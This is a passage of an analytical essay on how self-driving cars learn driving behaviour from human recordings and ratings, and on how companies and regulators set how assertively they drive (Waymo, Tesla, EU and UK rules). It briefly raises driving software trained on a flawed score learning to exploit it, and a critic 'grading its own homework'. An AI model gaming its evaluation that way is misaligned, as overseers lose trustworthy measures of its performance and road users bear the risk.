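TR 68 is guidance that exists alongside the rules Singapore teaches its human drivers. Garcia Guerra, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Behaviour Description Database for AVs in Singapore* and found that conflicts and gaps were hard to spot without working through specific traffic situations. Nevada's two rules on the centre turn lane are a similar example, because the problem with them becomes apparent only when a car has to turn left. Pedestrians and cyclists might be well placed to think of such situations, but they would first have to buy TR 68, which the Land Transport Authority directs companies to purchase from an online shop.

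## Can the car learn acceptable driving from people instead?

A company doesn't have to finish a rulebook before its cars can drive. Few people could define "reasonable safety", but most manage to drive with it, and a program can study what they do. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, notes that the traffic code can't specify how quickly drivers should slow down when somebody cuts them off. Recordings of good drivers show how quickly they slow down in that situation.

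Developers combine three ways of learning from people: copying recorded driving, inferring a cost function from it, and training the software on people's judgements of possible trajectories. Somebody still has to choose what counts as good driving, but they now do so by selecting the drivers, recordings and judges, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

### Copying recorded driving

To train a program to imitate drivers, engineers cut recordings of people driving into short clips. The program uses the start of each clip to predict the car's trajectory for the rest. A formula measures how far the prediction is from what the driver did, and training adjusts the program to reduce that distance. Nvidia's driving model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), uses two seconds of history to predict the next six.

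This method copies common offences along with everything else, because the formula measures only the distance from the recorded driver. More recordings of the same drivers would only make the copy more accurate. On the London side roads, 31 per cent of drivers gave way to waiting pedestrians. If, after three seconds, the drivers who carry on have travelled 15 metres and those who give way have stopped after 5, a program that minimises the squared distance will produce the average, about 12 metres. That could put the car in the pedestrian's path at a speed that no human driver chose. Newer planners avoid this averaging by generating several distinct trajectories. But picking one at random would still break the rule as often as people do, and always picking the most common one, as in the earlier example, would break it every time.

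Developers can remove bad driving before training. Nvidia's annotators label clips with the reasons for each driving decision and discard any that show illegal or unsafe behaviour. Some of the remaining clips show a car that doesn't yield to people who want to cross, either because it has the right of way or because they "intentionally yield" to it. Whoever sorts these clips has to distinguish a pedestrian who is politely letting the car through from one who doesn't dare to step out. The driver should have stopped for the pedestrian who didn't dare, under the Austrian decision on people who give up at a crossing.

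Strict filtering also distorts the data. Most vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one formal rule, and many of those that broke none probably had plenty of room. A program trained only on the rule-abiding vehicles would get few examples of dense traffic, where it most needs guidance.

Waymo used to rely heavily on data from human drivers but now depends on it less, and its cars have driven far more miles without a driver than with one, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A program called the Critic flags poor driving in the records, and the company generates better alternatives and trains the cars on them. The software also practises in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties.

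Much therefore depends on what the Critic flags. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking, and explains that without a good Critic the driving software might be "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the Critic and the driving software from the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems. The company also uses feedback from riders and communities, though riders are probably much easier to ask than pedestrians.

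### Inferring a cost function

The second method is inverse reinforcement learning, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes its basic loop. A program learns to score experts' trajectories higher than other trajectories. A planner then looks for trajectories that score well. If the planner's driving still differs from the experts', the program adjusts the scoring and the planner tries again.

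Motional has tested a simpler version on public roads. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, trained it on 1,360 hours of expert driving. For each recorded moment, the software generates candidate trajectories and finds the one closest to what the human did, leaving out any that would have led to a collision. A neural network gives every candidate i a score z, which it converts into a probability:

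P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Three candidates that score 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the human's choice. On the road, the car takes the candidate with the highest score.

The system drove more than 500 miles around Las Vegas, controlling its speed along a lane. In theory, it can recognise human-like driving in a situation where it has no recording to copy. But engineers still chose much of what it learned. They weighted errors in speed five times as heavily as errors in position, and the search that generates the candidates uses a cost function whose weights they set by hand. Under those weights, half a second of contact with another car at a speed difference of 1 metre per second adds about the same penalty as driving 36 km/h below the speed limit, instead of at it, for four seconds.

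Aurora uses the same approach in its trucks. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains that the software proposes many behaviours and ranks them using a reward learned from expert drivers. Engineers add fixed rules, such as never leaving the roadway and never causing one collision to avoid another. The rules cover events that even experts may never have experienced, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* also adds separate training signals for collisions and leaving the road, so that expert behaviour isn't the only guide.

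### Hurried, careless or polite?

The reward function a car learns from drivers may still misrepresent what they wanted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, so demonstrations alone can't identify the right one.

An attempt to measure drivers' selfishness shows how this matters. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, described each driver by an angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation. A driver with angle φ tries to maximise

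cos(φ) × reward to self + sin(φ) × reward to the other driver

Suppose letting a car merge delays the driver behind it by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 6 seconds. The table shows what letting the car in is worth to four kinds of driver.

| Type of driver | Angle | Value of letting the car in |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | +6.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | +2.8 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 |
| Competitive | −45° | −5.7 |

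Drivers with an angle above about 18° let the car in, and the others close the gap.

Schwarting and colleagues used recordings from US Highway 101 in California to infer drivers' reward functions. They then estimated each driver's angle from moment to moment by finding the value that best predicted the car's movements. They tested this on 92 merges, against a baseline model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error in predicted positions by 5 per cent. Adding the best fixed angle for each driver brought the reduction to 18 per cent, and letting the angle change during the merge brought it to 25 per cent. Drivers who were merging appeared more competitive than those who weren't.

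The angle clearly helps with prediction, but it probably doesn't measure character. In one merge, the second driver looked egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when they dropped back to make room, and egoistic again once the first car had merged. People's values don't change that fast. Merging drivers may also look competitive simply because their lane is about to end.

The estimate also depends on knowing how much the driver values their own time. Somebody rushing to hospital might count each of their own seconds as four. The two seconds they would lose by letting the car in then count as eight, so they close the gap even if they care about the other driver as much as themselves. A selfish driver with time to spare also closes it, and so may one who is looking at a phone. A driver who leaves a large gap could be polite or daydreaming. The car's recorded movements can be the same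 whatever the driver's reason, but only some of these drivers are worth copying.

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) adds that some rewards can't be cleanly separated into those for oneself and those for others, since avoiding a collision benefits both drivers. Even a perfect estimate of how much people care about others wouldn't settle how much the car should. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial setting may be desirable for a self-driving car, but also that users could choose the angle or the car could become more competitive when merging.

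### Asking people to judge trajectories

The third method is to ask people directly. Usually, people compare two trajectories, a program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and engineers train the planner to produce trajectories that the program rates highly. Companies use similar training to make chatbots more helpful. Aurora has people label simulated scenes when recordings of experts are missing or uninformative. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk about Waymo's research, Vanhoucke presents preference training as a step that comes after training the planner to copy experts.

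The instructions given to raters can determine much of what counts as acceptable driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 rare driving situations that Waymo released for research. For each situation in the validation set, trained raters scored three possible five-second trajectories. Each trajectory started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. They could deduct more when a trajectory had several faults.

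By this arithmetic, a trajectory with one near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so a single safety fault wouldn't fail it. Raters presumably used their discretion in serious cases. But the 2:1 ratio still trades danger against delay, much as hand-written reward functions do, and Waymo set it before the raters saw any trajectories. The description of the labelling doesn't give the raters' country, and the dataset hides the names of the cities.

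The benchmark's scoring also loses some of the detail in these ratings. At 40 km/h or more, a planner's trajectory gets full credit if, after three seconds, it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of one the raters liked. After five seconds, the tolerance grows to 1.8 and 7.2 metres. If the raters' favourite passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, a trajectory that leaves 60 centimetres can score just as well. The minimum score is 4, even for a trajectory that turns the wrong way.

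Still, the ratings capture something that imitation misses. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries to a public competition and found only a weak link between how closely a planner followed the recorded path and how well it scored with the raters. One planner, WayNet, was among the closest to the recordings but scored lower than most with the raters. Training directly on the raters' score seems to help. Poutine, which was trained this way, scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was trained on distance from the recorded path, scored 7.56, though the two also used different data. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists scores of 7.84 and 7.86 for two other planners, SimWAM and FROST-Drive. A planner trained on the score could also learn to exploit its flaws, such as the generous tolerance beside the cyclist.

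Some researchers infer preferences without asking people to judge the driving. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) derives them from recordings of experts and uses them to make simulated traffic more realistic. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but the preferences again depend on whose driving was recorded.

### The style people think is theirs

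A private car could learn to drive like its owner. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would want this, using 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out some of the steering wobble so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

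Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. But on each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they *thought* was closest to theirs, and between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving. The style people believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual driving. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own lane change.

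The study had only 15 participants, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. The main statistical test counted each person's four tasks separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. Preferences depended on the task too. When the task involved changing lanes around a slowing car, people on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that a car can learn what its owner wants by watching them drive. Asking owners to pick "my style" from a menu may work better, even if the style they pick isn't how they actually drive.

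### Should the passenger choose?

Researchers are building cars that adapt to their users. *Drive My Way* (2026) learns a driver's long-term habits and responds to instructions about driving style. It measures the effect on speed, acceleration, lane changes, following distance and travel time.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, deliberately made a planner more aggressive. They started with moments when a human driver had taken over from the software. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too conservative" and "too aggressive", and used them to find scenes where driving style matters. They then collected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving and rewarded the planner for staying close to what those drivers did.

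Five professional annotators compared the trajectories without knowing which planner had produced each one. In 75 per cent of comparisons, they judged the retrained planner better than or tied with the original at matching the requested style. However, the researchers had picked the 199 test scenes because the original planner did badly in them, and the annotators were judging whether the driving was aggressive enough, not whether it was acceptable.

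In one example, the original planner stayed behind vulnerable road users (pedestrians and cyclists), while the retrained one moved into the opposite lane to pass them as a vehicle approached. In another, the retrained planner passed someone at a higher speed than the original had. Both changes benefit the passenger, but people outside the car bear much of the risk. They also can't correct the software when they find the car too bold, whereas a driver who finds it too timid can take over.

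Choosing how a self-driving car drives is different from choosing how to drive yourself, because human drivers answer for their choices. A taxi driver can also refuse when a passenger asks for more speed. There is little reason to refuse preferences that mostly affect the passenger, such as gentle acceleration on an empty road or a slower route with fewer bends. The passenger's preferences should matter much less in deciding how much room to leave a cyclist or how small a gap to accept in front of a pedestrian. A company could let passengers choose any style that stays below a fixed limit on risk to others, like the ceiling suggested earlier for shortening journeys. Tesla's selectable driving modes raise the same question of who bears the risk.

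Passengers may not object to such a limit. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey that asked how a self-driving car should drive in everyday traffic situations. Participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. But the earlier surveys on sacrificing passengers showed that people may approve of a car they wouldn't buy.

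### Checking a driver that nobody specified

Engineers can test rule-based software against its rules. When a car has learned to drive from people, there may be no agreed statement of what it should have done, so engineers have to use indirect evidence.

One option is to ask several people whether a piece of driving was acceptable and see how often they agree. Low agreement suggests that the instructions are vague or that people want different things. High agreement is harder to interpret. *Alpamayo-R1* used GPT-5 to check explanations of driving decisions and found that GPT-5 matched human evaluators 92 per cent of the time. That supports using GPT-5 to check labels, but it isn't evidence that the driving was good. Raters who follow the same guidelines may agree only because of the guidelines, and five annotators in one country can't represent pedestrians in another. Averaging raters' answers,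 as Li and colleagues did to reduce individual bias, can hide disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

Rule checks are more consistent. Waymo's cars run a separate program that checks each planned trajectory against traffic law and physical limits before the car follows it. Engineers can also run similar checks on recordings afterwards, as researchers did with the German motorway traffic. These checks catch clear offences, such as running a red light. But to check whether the car slowed at the right rate after somebody cut in, they need a number from an engineer, and that number may itself come from the drivers being examined. Tomov and colleagues, for example, took their limits for comfortable braking and acceleration from expert driving, so a planner that copies those experts' abrupt braking would pass.

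Crash rates can be compared without anyone having to define good driving. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, over more than 170 million driverless miles to the end of 2025. The percentage depends on whether the count covers injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. These are the company's own figures, but differences that large are strong evidence that the cars are safer overall.

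Deaths are too rare to give the same confidence. At the average American rate, ordinary traffic would produce about two deaths over that distance, with a 15 per cent chance of none. Frequent software updates make the problem worse. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and has one kind of crash every 10 million miles on average. An update that doubled the rate would raise the expected monthly total from two to four, but the fleet would have four or more such crashes in about one month in seven even without the update.

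Crash counts also miss people who change their behaviour to stay safe. If a fleet's cars pass so close that some cyclists stop using a road, collisions with cyclists there may fall, improving the fleet's record.

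## Who decides how assertively the car drives?

Crash counts can't determine how soon a robotaxi should start moving after a pedestrian crosses in front of it, or how closely it may pass a cyclist. So far, the companies have mostly made these choices themselves. One software update can change how every car in a fleet drives, and in the United States no federal regulator has to approve it first.

### "Confidently assertive"

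Waymo's cars used to yield so readily that drivers in a hurry didn't want to be behind one. At stop signs, they let everyone else go first. During 2025 their driving became more assertive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes two of them changing lanes together in a San Francisco tunnel. Another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it rather than wait its turn, then changed lanes without signalling.

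Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He argues that Waymo could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that a car that is too passive disrupts traffic for everyone else. His colleague David Margines adds that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other road users expect. Margines also says the changes have made the cars safer, but SFist, which reported his remarks, had not seen the data.

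The argument about predictability works better for drivers than for pedestrians. Marc Schreiber was crossing in front of a Waymo at a crosswalk, and it began to accelerate as soon as he was past it. He told Bindley that this caught him off guard. A human driver might well have done the same, but Schreiber was surprised because he had learned to expect Waymos to wait.

Going round a double-parked truck is the easiest of the new habits to defend. Ludwick points out that drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and that a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line. Waymo's cars now do too. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, had once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. If the car can detect that the other lane is clear, crossing the line puts hardly anyone at risk and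 lets the people waiting behind it move.

The rolling start at a crosswalk is harder to judge. Suppose the pedestrian has 5 metres left to walk after passing the front of the car. Moving off at once saves about three and a half seconds. By the official American values for time and life, that saving justifies a risk of death of roughly 1 in 600 million. The real risk may be lower, since the car is moving slowly and can stop if the person turns back. But those values leave out the fright, which is probably the main harm and falls entirely on the pedestrian. SFist calls the manoeuvre technically against the rules, but that is debatable because California law doesn't state when the duty to yield to someone crossing ends.

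Cyclists have a stronger complaint. Christopher White, who runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, says Waymo's cars regularly pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, the company told campaigners that keeping out of the lanes was "too high a bar", because customers expect to get out there. One cyclist is suing Waymo after being hit by a door that a passenger opened while getting out in a bike lane. Waymo has chosen to spare its customers a short walk even though this endangers other people. No conflict between traffic rules forces that choice, unless the only alternative is stopping in the traffic lane.

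### Stopped school buses

Waymo's most serious traffic offences probably didn't result from a decision to make its cars assertive. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases by early December 2025, when Waymo announced a recall of just over 3,000 cars. A software recall involves a formal notice to the federal regulator, NHTSA, and an update, but the cars can stay on the road. Streetsblog reports that the cars kept passing buses after an update and that Waymo refused to halt its service around schools.

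Nobody at Waymo argues that its cars should pass a stopped school bus, so this looks like a failure to carry out an agreed instruction. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised the cars' speed in Santa Monica, told Streetsblog that a big change to software can bring new problems. If so, an update that makes a car drive more assertively at crosswalks might also make it worse at something its engineers didn't mean to change. There is no public evidence that this happened with the buses.

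The episode shows how little say local people have. A school district can ask Waymo to stay away at drop-off time, but Texas bars its cities from regulating self-driving cars. California leaves permits to two state agencies, and a 2024 bill to give cities there more power failed.

### A notice for a car with no driver

One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were discussing how human Waymo's self-driving cars were becoming when one of the cars made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. The officers turned on their lights and the car pulled over. A Waymo employee apologised through a speaker. The officers could do nothing more, because California police could not then ticket a car without a driver.

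Ludwick's point about conflicting rules doesn't cover this case. A car that obeyed the sign would have taken a longer route but would not have blocked anybody. Ludwick declined to discuss individual incidents, so it isn't clear whether the car missed the sign or ignored it.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law has let officers send a self-driving car's manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

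This gives the state a record of offences that cause no crash. It also leaves the department with a difficult choice about cars that cross a double yellow line to get round a truck. Police officers can, and routinely do, overlook drivers who do this because each case is separate, but Waymo's cars do it as company policy. If the department acts on the resulting notices, the cars will have to wait behind trucks. If it ignores them, it will in effect have amended the traffic code for one class of vehicle without consulting anyone.

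### What a good crash record leaves out

Waymo answers most criticism with its safety figures. When Bindley asked about the new driving style, a spokeswoman said the cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver and had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. The company's later figures, which cover more miles, are similar.

Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's count. The comparison also needs an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, which is easier to dispute. Swiss Re, an insurer with no obvious reason to favour self-driving cars, worked with Waymo on a separate comparison with human drivers, published in 2024. That study found 92 per cent fewer liability claims for injuries and 88 per cent fewer for property damage over 25.3 million miles. Waymo employees co-wrote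 it, so it is only partly independent, but it used insurance claims rather than crash reports and its results agree with the company's figures.

Streetsblog looked at whole cities instead and found no improvement. In San Francisco, traffic injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. Those injury figures amount to a 0.4 per cent increase, though the article gives 2.6 per cent. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

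These totals are poor evidence against Waymo. If its cars drove 2 per cent of all the miles in San Francisco and prevented nine in ten of the injuries human drivers would have caused over that distance, the city would have about 50 fewer injuries a year. Chance alone can move a total of 2,900 by that much. David Zipper, a transport writer quoted in the article, makes a better objection. If people make extra car trips because of robotaxis, or take them instead of buses and trains, a city could have more crashes even though each robotaxi mile is safer than a human-driven one.

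Even if Waymo's figures are accurate, they don't show that the rolling start is acceptable. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers injure 100 people and Waymo's cars injure 10, including one pedestrian hit by a car that set off too early at a crosswalk. If the rolling start triples that kind of injury, the total rises from 10 to 12. Waymo can still report 88 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers, even though two more pedestrians are hurt.

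To judge whether a manoeuvre is safe, one needs to compare the car with the same car driving without that manoeuvre, not with human drivers. Waymo's safety record probably comes mostly from its cars' constant attention and quick reactions, which they would keep if they waited for pedestrians to reach the kerb. Waymo could make the right comparison possible by publishing how often its cars came close to hitting pedestrians at the same crosswalks before and after the update. Those figures would also test Margines's claim that assertiveness made the cars safer.

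Koopman objects to how companies use their overall safety record. He told Streetsblog that "they want a social license to break rules in dangerous ways" on the grounds that they may save lives one day. This is too dismissive of the evidence for fewer injuries, which is already good. But he is right that a company can't justify the risks it chose to take on one street by citing injuries prevented on another.

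### From "Sloth" to "Mad Max"

Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, can choose how assertively the car drives. American drivers have five modes, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Just Auto, these range from one that drives below the speed limit to one that exceeds it more aggressively than the others.

An earlier set of profiles led to a recall. From late 2020, some of Tesla's test software let cars roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). They did so only where every road into the junction had a stop sign and a limit of 30 mph or less, and where the car had a clear view and detected nobody moving nearby. Many careful drivers do the same on an empty street. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the feature off. It said it knew of no crashes.

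NHTSA has not so far made Tesla remove the modes that exceed the speed limit. When Mad Max appeared in October 2025, the agency asked the company for information and noted that the driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. But the driver was also fully responsible in the 2022 rolling-stop case, and had chosen the profile. At 9 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second can stop within 2 metres, so the rolling stop was very likely less dangerous than driving well above the limit. NHTSA may have treated the two differently because a car either stops at a stop sign or doesn't, while a little speeding is so common that few people think of it as an offence.

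NHTSA is also investigating traffic offences that drivers did not ask the car to commit. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of the supervised system breaking traffic law, for example by running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes. In its June 2026 *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, asked European ministers why they should adopt a system that US authorities were still investigating.

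On 9 October 2026, NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis break the speed limit in school zones. The petition covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. According to AutoSpies, the evidence consists of one complaint to the agency, three social media reports and three video links. The agency has yet to decide whether to open a full investigation. If the allegation is true, Tesla can't reply that the driver chose the speed, because these cars have no driver.

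### Ten per cent over the limit

European regulators approve a system before drivers can use it, whereas US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving system after more than 18 months of tests. RDW used a procedure that lets new technology onto the market provisionally, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026). The approval applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it while they waited for an EU-wide vote.

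RDW stresses that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. The European version has no Mad Max mode, but it did have a speed offset, a setting that lets the driver choose how far above the posted limit the system drives. CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech* reports that the offset could be as much as 50 per cent.

The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's main roads, argued in a letter of 30 April that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits "risks undermining the legal framework" and the safety benefits that people expect from automation. It wanted EU countries to vote against approval unless Tesla removed the feature. Danish and Estonian officials accepted the system because the driver remains responsible, including for keeping to the limit, though the Estonian official was still concerned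 about speeding. These positions appear in a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE.

The Danish and Estonian reasoning settles whom the police should fine, but it is a weaker answer to the Swedish objection, which is about how many cars will speed. Drivers who control their own speed have to keep pressing the pedal and watching for cameras to stay above the limit, and they often slow down when they check the speedometer again. A system with an offset holds the extra speed until the driver intervenes. The people outside the car never agreed to that setting, and a fine after a crash does little for them.

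In October the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a compromise under which Tesla would cap the margin at 10 per cent and rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany would press for approval across the EU. *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Bilger had discussed the system with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on 9 September, and that the conversation became public only when the ministry answered a parliamentary question.

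RDW approved the change on 3 November. It confirmed that the maximum margin fell from 50 to 10 per cent, in a statement that Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) quotes in French translation. The margin also resets to zero every time the driver starts the car. The table compares stopping distances under the two caps, using the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the car at the kerb.

| Posted limit | Stopping distance at the limit | At 10% over | At 50% over |
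|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 16 m (33 km/h) | 25 m (45 km/h) |
| 100 km/h | 87 m | 102 m (110 km/h) | 175 m (150 km/h) |
| 130 km/h | 136 m | 161 m (143 km/h) | 280 m (195 km/h) |

The old cap was very hard to justify, at least in towns, where it let a car go fast enough to need almost twice the normal distance to stop for a child. The new cap is much safer, but its risk is not trivial. Under the power model described earlier, traffic moving 10 per cent faster would have 28 to 46 per cent more fatal crashes.

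Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's stated reason for letting the car slightly exceed the speed limit is that doing so can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic. That may be true on a motorway where everyone else is doing 140 km/h, but it is a poor reason in a 30 km/h zone, where the same percentage applies. It also doesn't explain why the margin is 10 percent rather than 5.

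A second update, which RDW approved later in November, strengthens the argument from responsibility. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, the driver must now scroll a control wheel upward to set a maximum speed above the one displayed, and the speed-limit sign on the screen pulses red while the car is over the limit. These settings make it hard to speed by accident. But the Swedish Transport Administration had asked Tesla to remove the feature, and drivers can still knowingly choose to exceed the limit, though by a smaller margin.

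### The vote in Brussels

The EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, a group of national representatives, decides whether to approve the system. It had not voted by early December but may do so on 15 December (ETSC's *Q&A*, 2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to the Danish road authority, if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it end too.

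France had shared Sweden's concern about speeding, and in November it still refused to authorise the system as it stood. On 4 December it announced it would vote in favour (Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026)). By then ten countries had recognised the Dutch approval, and Germany and Italy had called for a quick decision. If these 12, France and the Netherlands all vote yes, Tesla would have 14 countries with about 62 per cent of the population, just short of both thresholds. A yes from either Spain or Poland would be enough to meet them. Countries that recognise the approval don't have to vote for it, though, and in June Estonia had not decided how it would vote.

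The evidence before the committee is partly confidential. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of its own testing, as well as data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. Reuters showed Tesla's own safety statistics to 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten criticised them. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, nevertheless refused to reopen the approval, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

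RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define "relevant". Ordinary Dutch traffic would cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance on average, so the distance is far too short to judge the risk of fatal crashes. A count of minor crashes could be more informative if RDW published one.

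ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects to the procedure as well as the evidence. It complains that the committee meets in private and that road-safety groups have no formal way to take part. This is a fair criticism, since the decision affects how fast people may drive past others' homes. Still, the process gave Swedish officials leverage that nobody in San Francisco had over the rolling start. Because a vote was coming, they could force the speed offset onto the agenda, and Tesla cut the margin by four-fifths before the vote.

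### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is trying to set a general standard for self-driving cars by law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which regulators will use to authorise vehicles and to check how they perform afterwards. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

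The phrase comes from existing law. A human driver in Britain is guilty of careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and courts have applied that test for decades. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Its weakness is that careful and competent drivers don't all do the same thing. On the London side roads, most drivers didn't give way to pedestrians. Either most of those drivers were not careful and competent, or a self-driving car is also allowed to ignore the Highway Code's advice there. A court can decide which is true after a crash, but Waymo needs to know before its cars drive there. After the Santa Monica collision, Koopman appealed to much the same imaginary driver, but Waymo's supporters could have imagined one who drove at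 17 mph.

The standard also leaves open whether safety is judged by the fleet's crash record or by each piece of driving. If it is judged by the record, a company with few crashes could keep its rolling starts. The Act partly prevents this by also requiring an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, but somebody then has to decide what is acceptable. The government collected evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

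British law makes it clearer who is accountable for how an authorised car drives. Once the car is driving itself, the company behind it is responsible, and regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. Because the company could be penalised if the car speeds, and the passenger could not be prosecuted, the company has little reason to offer an aggressive setting such as a "Mad Max" mode.

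### A UN regulation on automated driving

Car companies would rather not design for a different standard in each country, and governments already agree on many vehicle rules through the United Nations. A UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving in January 2026. It replaces detailed hardware requirements with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. A vote to adopt it was due in June, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026).

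EVXL also credits the draft with making the Dutch approval of Tesla's system possible. This is doubtful, because RDW insists that the system is not self-driving, and driver assistance has its own UN rules. The campaign group ETSC complains in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's software appears to go beyond even the next version of those rules. If ETSC is right, RDW moved ahead of an international agreement that the Dutch government was helping to write.

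A safety case suits software that learns from recordings, because no list of required parts could show that it drives well. But a safety case also lets the manufacturer choose much of what it has to prove. A company could argue that its cars rarely injure anyone at crosswalks and never mention how close they come to pedestrians. An inspector can reject that argument only by applying a standard of acceptable driving from outside the safety case. Industry standards on safe distances don't define acceptable driving either.

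International rules are also slow to change, and the United States isn't bound by the UN type-approval system that European countries use. International rules are better suited to requirements that should be the same everywhere, such as keeping records of near misses, than to deciding how long a car should wait behind a truck in San Francisco.

### Asking the people outside the car

None of these bodies has to consult pedestrians about rolling starts. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) tried out a way of doing so in Britain. They wanted material for "ethical goal functions", mathematical descriptions of the behaviour society wants from a vehicle, which they think should have democratic legitimacy. They surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus in a city.

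Participants cared most about safety, legality and trust, and least about cost. Reed and colleagues drew up a list of "red lines" that seemed to have broad support. These included requirements that self-driving vehicles improve road safety, protect all road users equally, and not take risks to save time or money.

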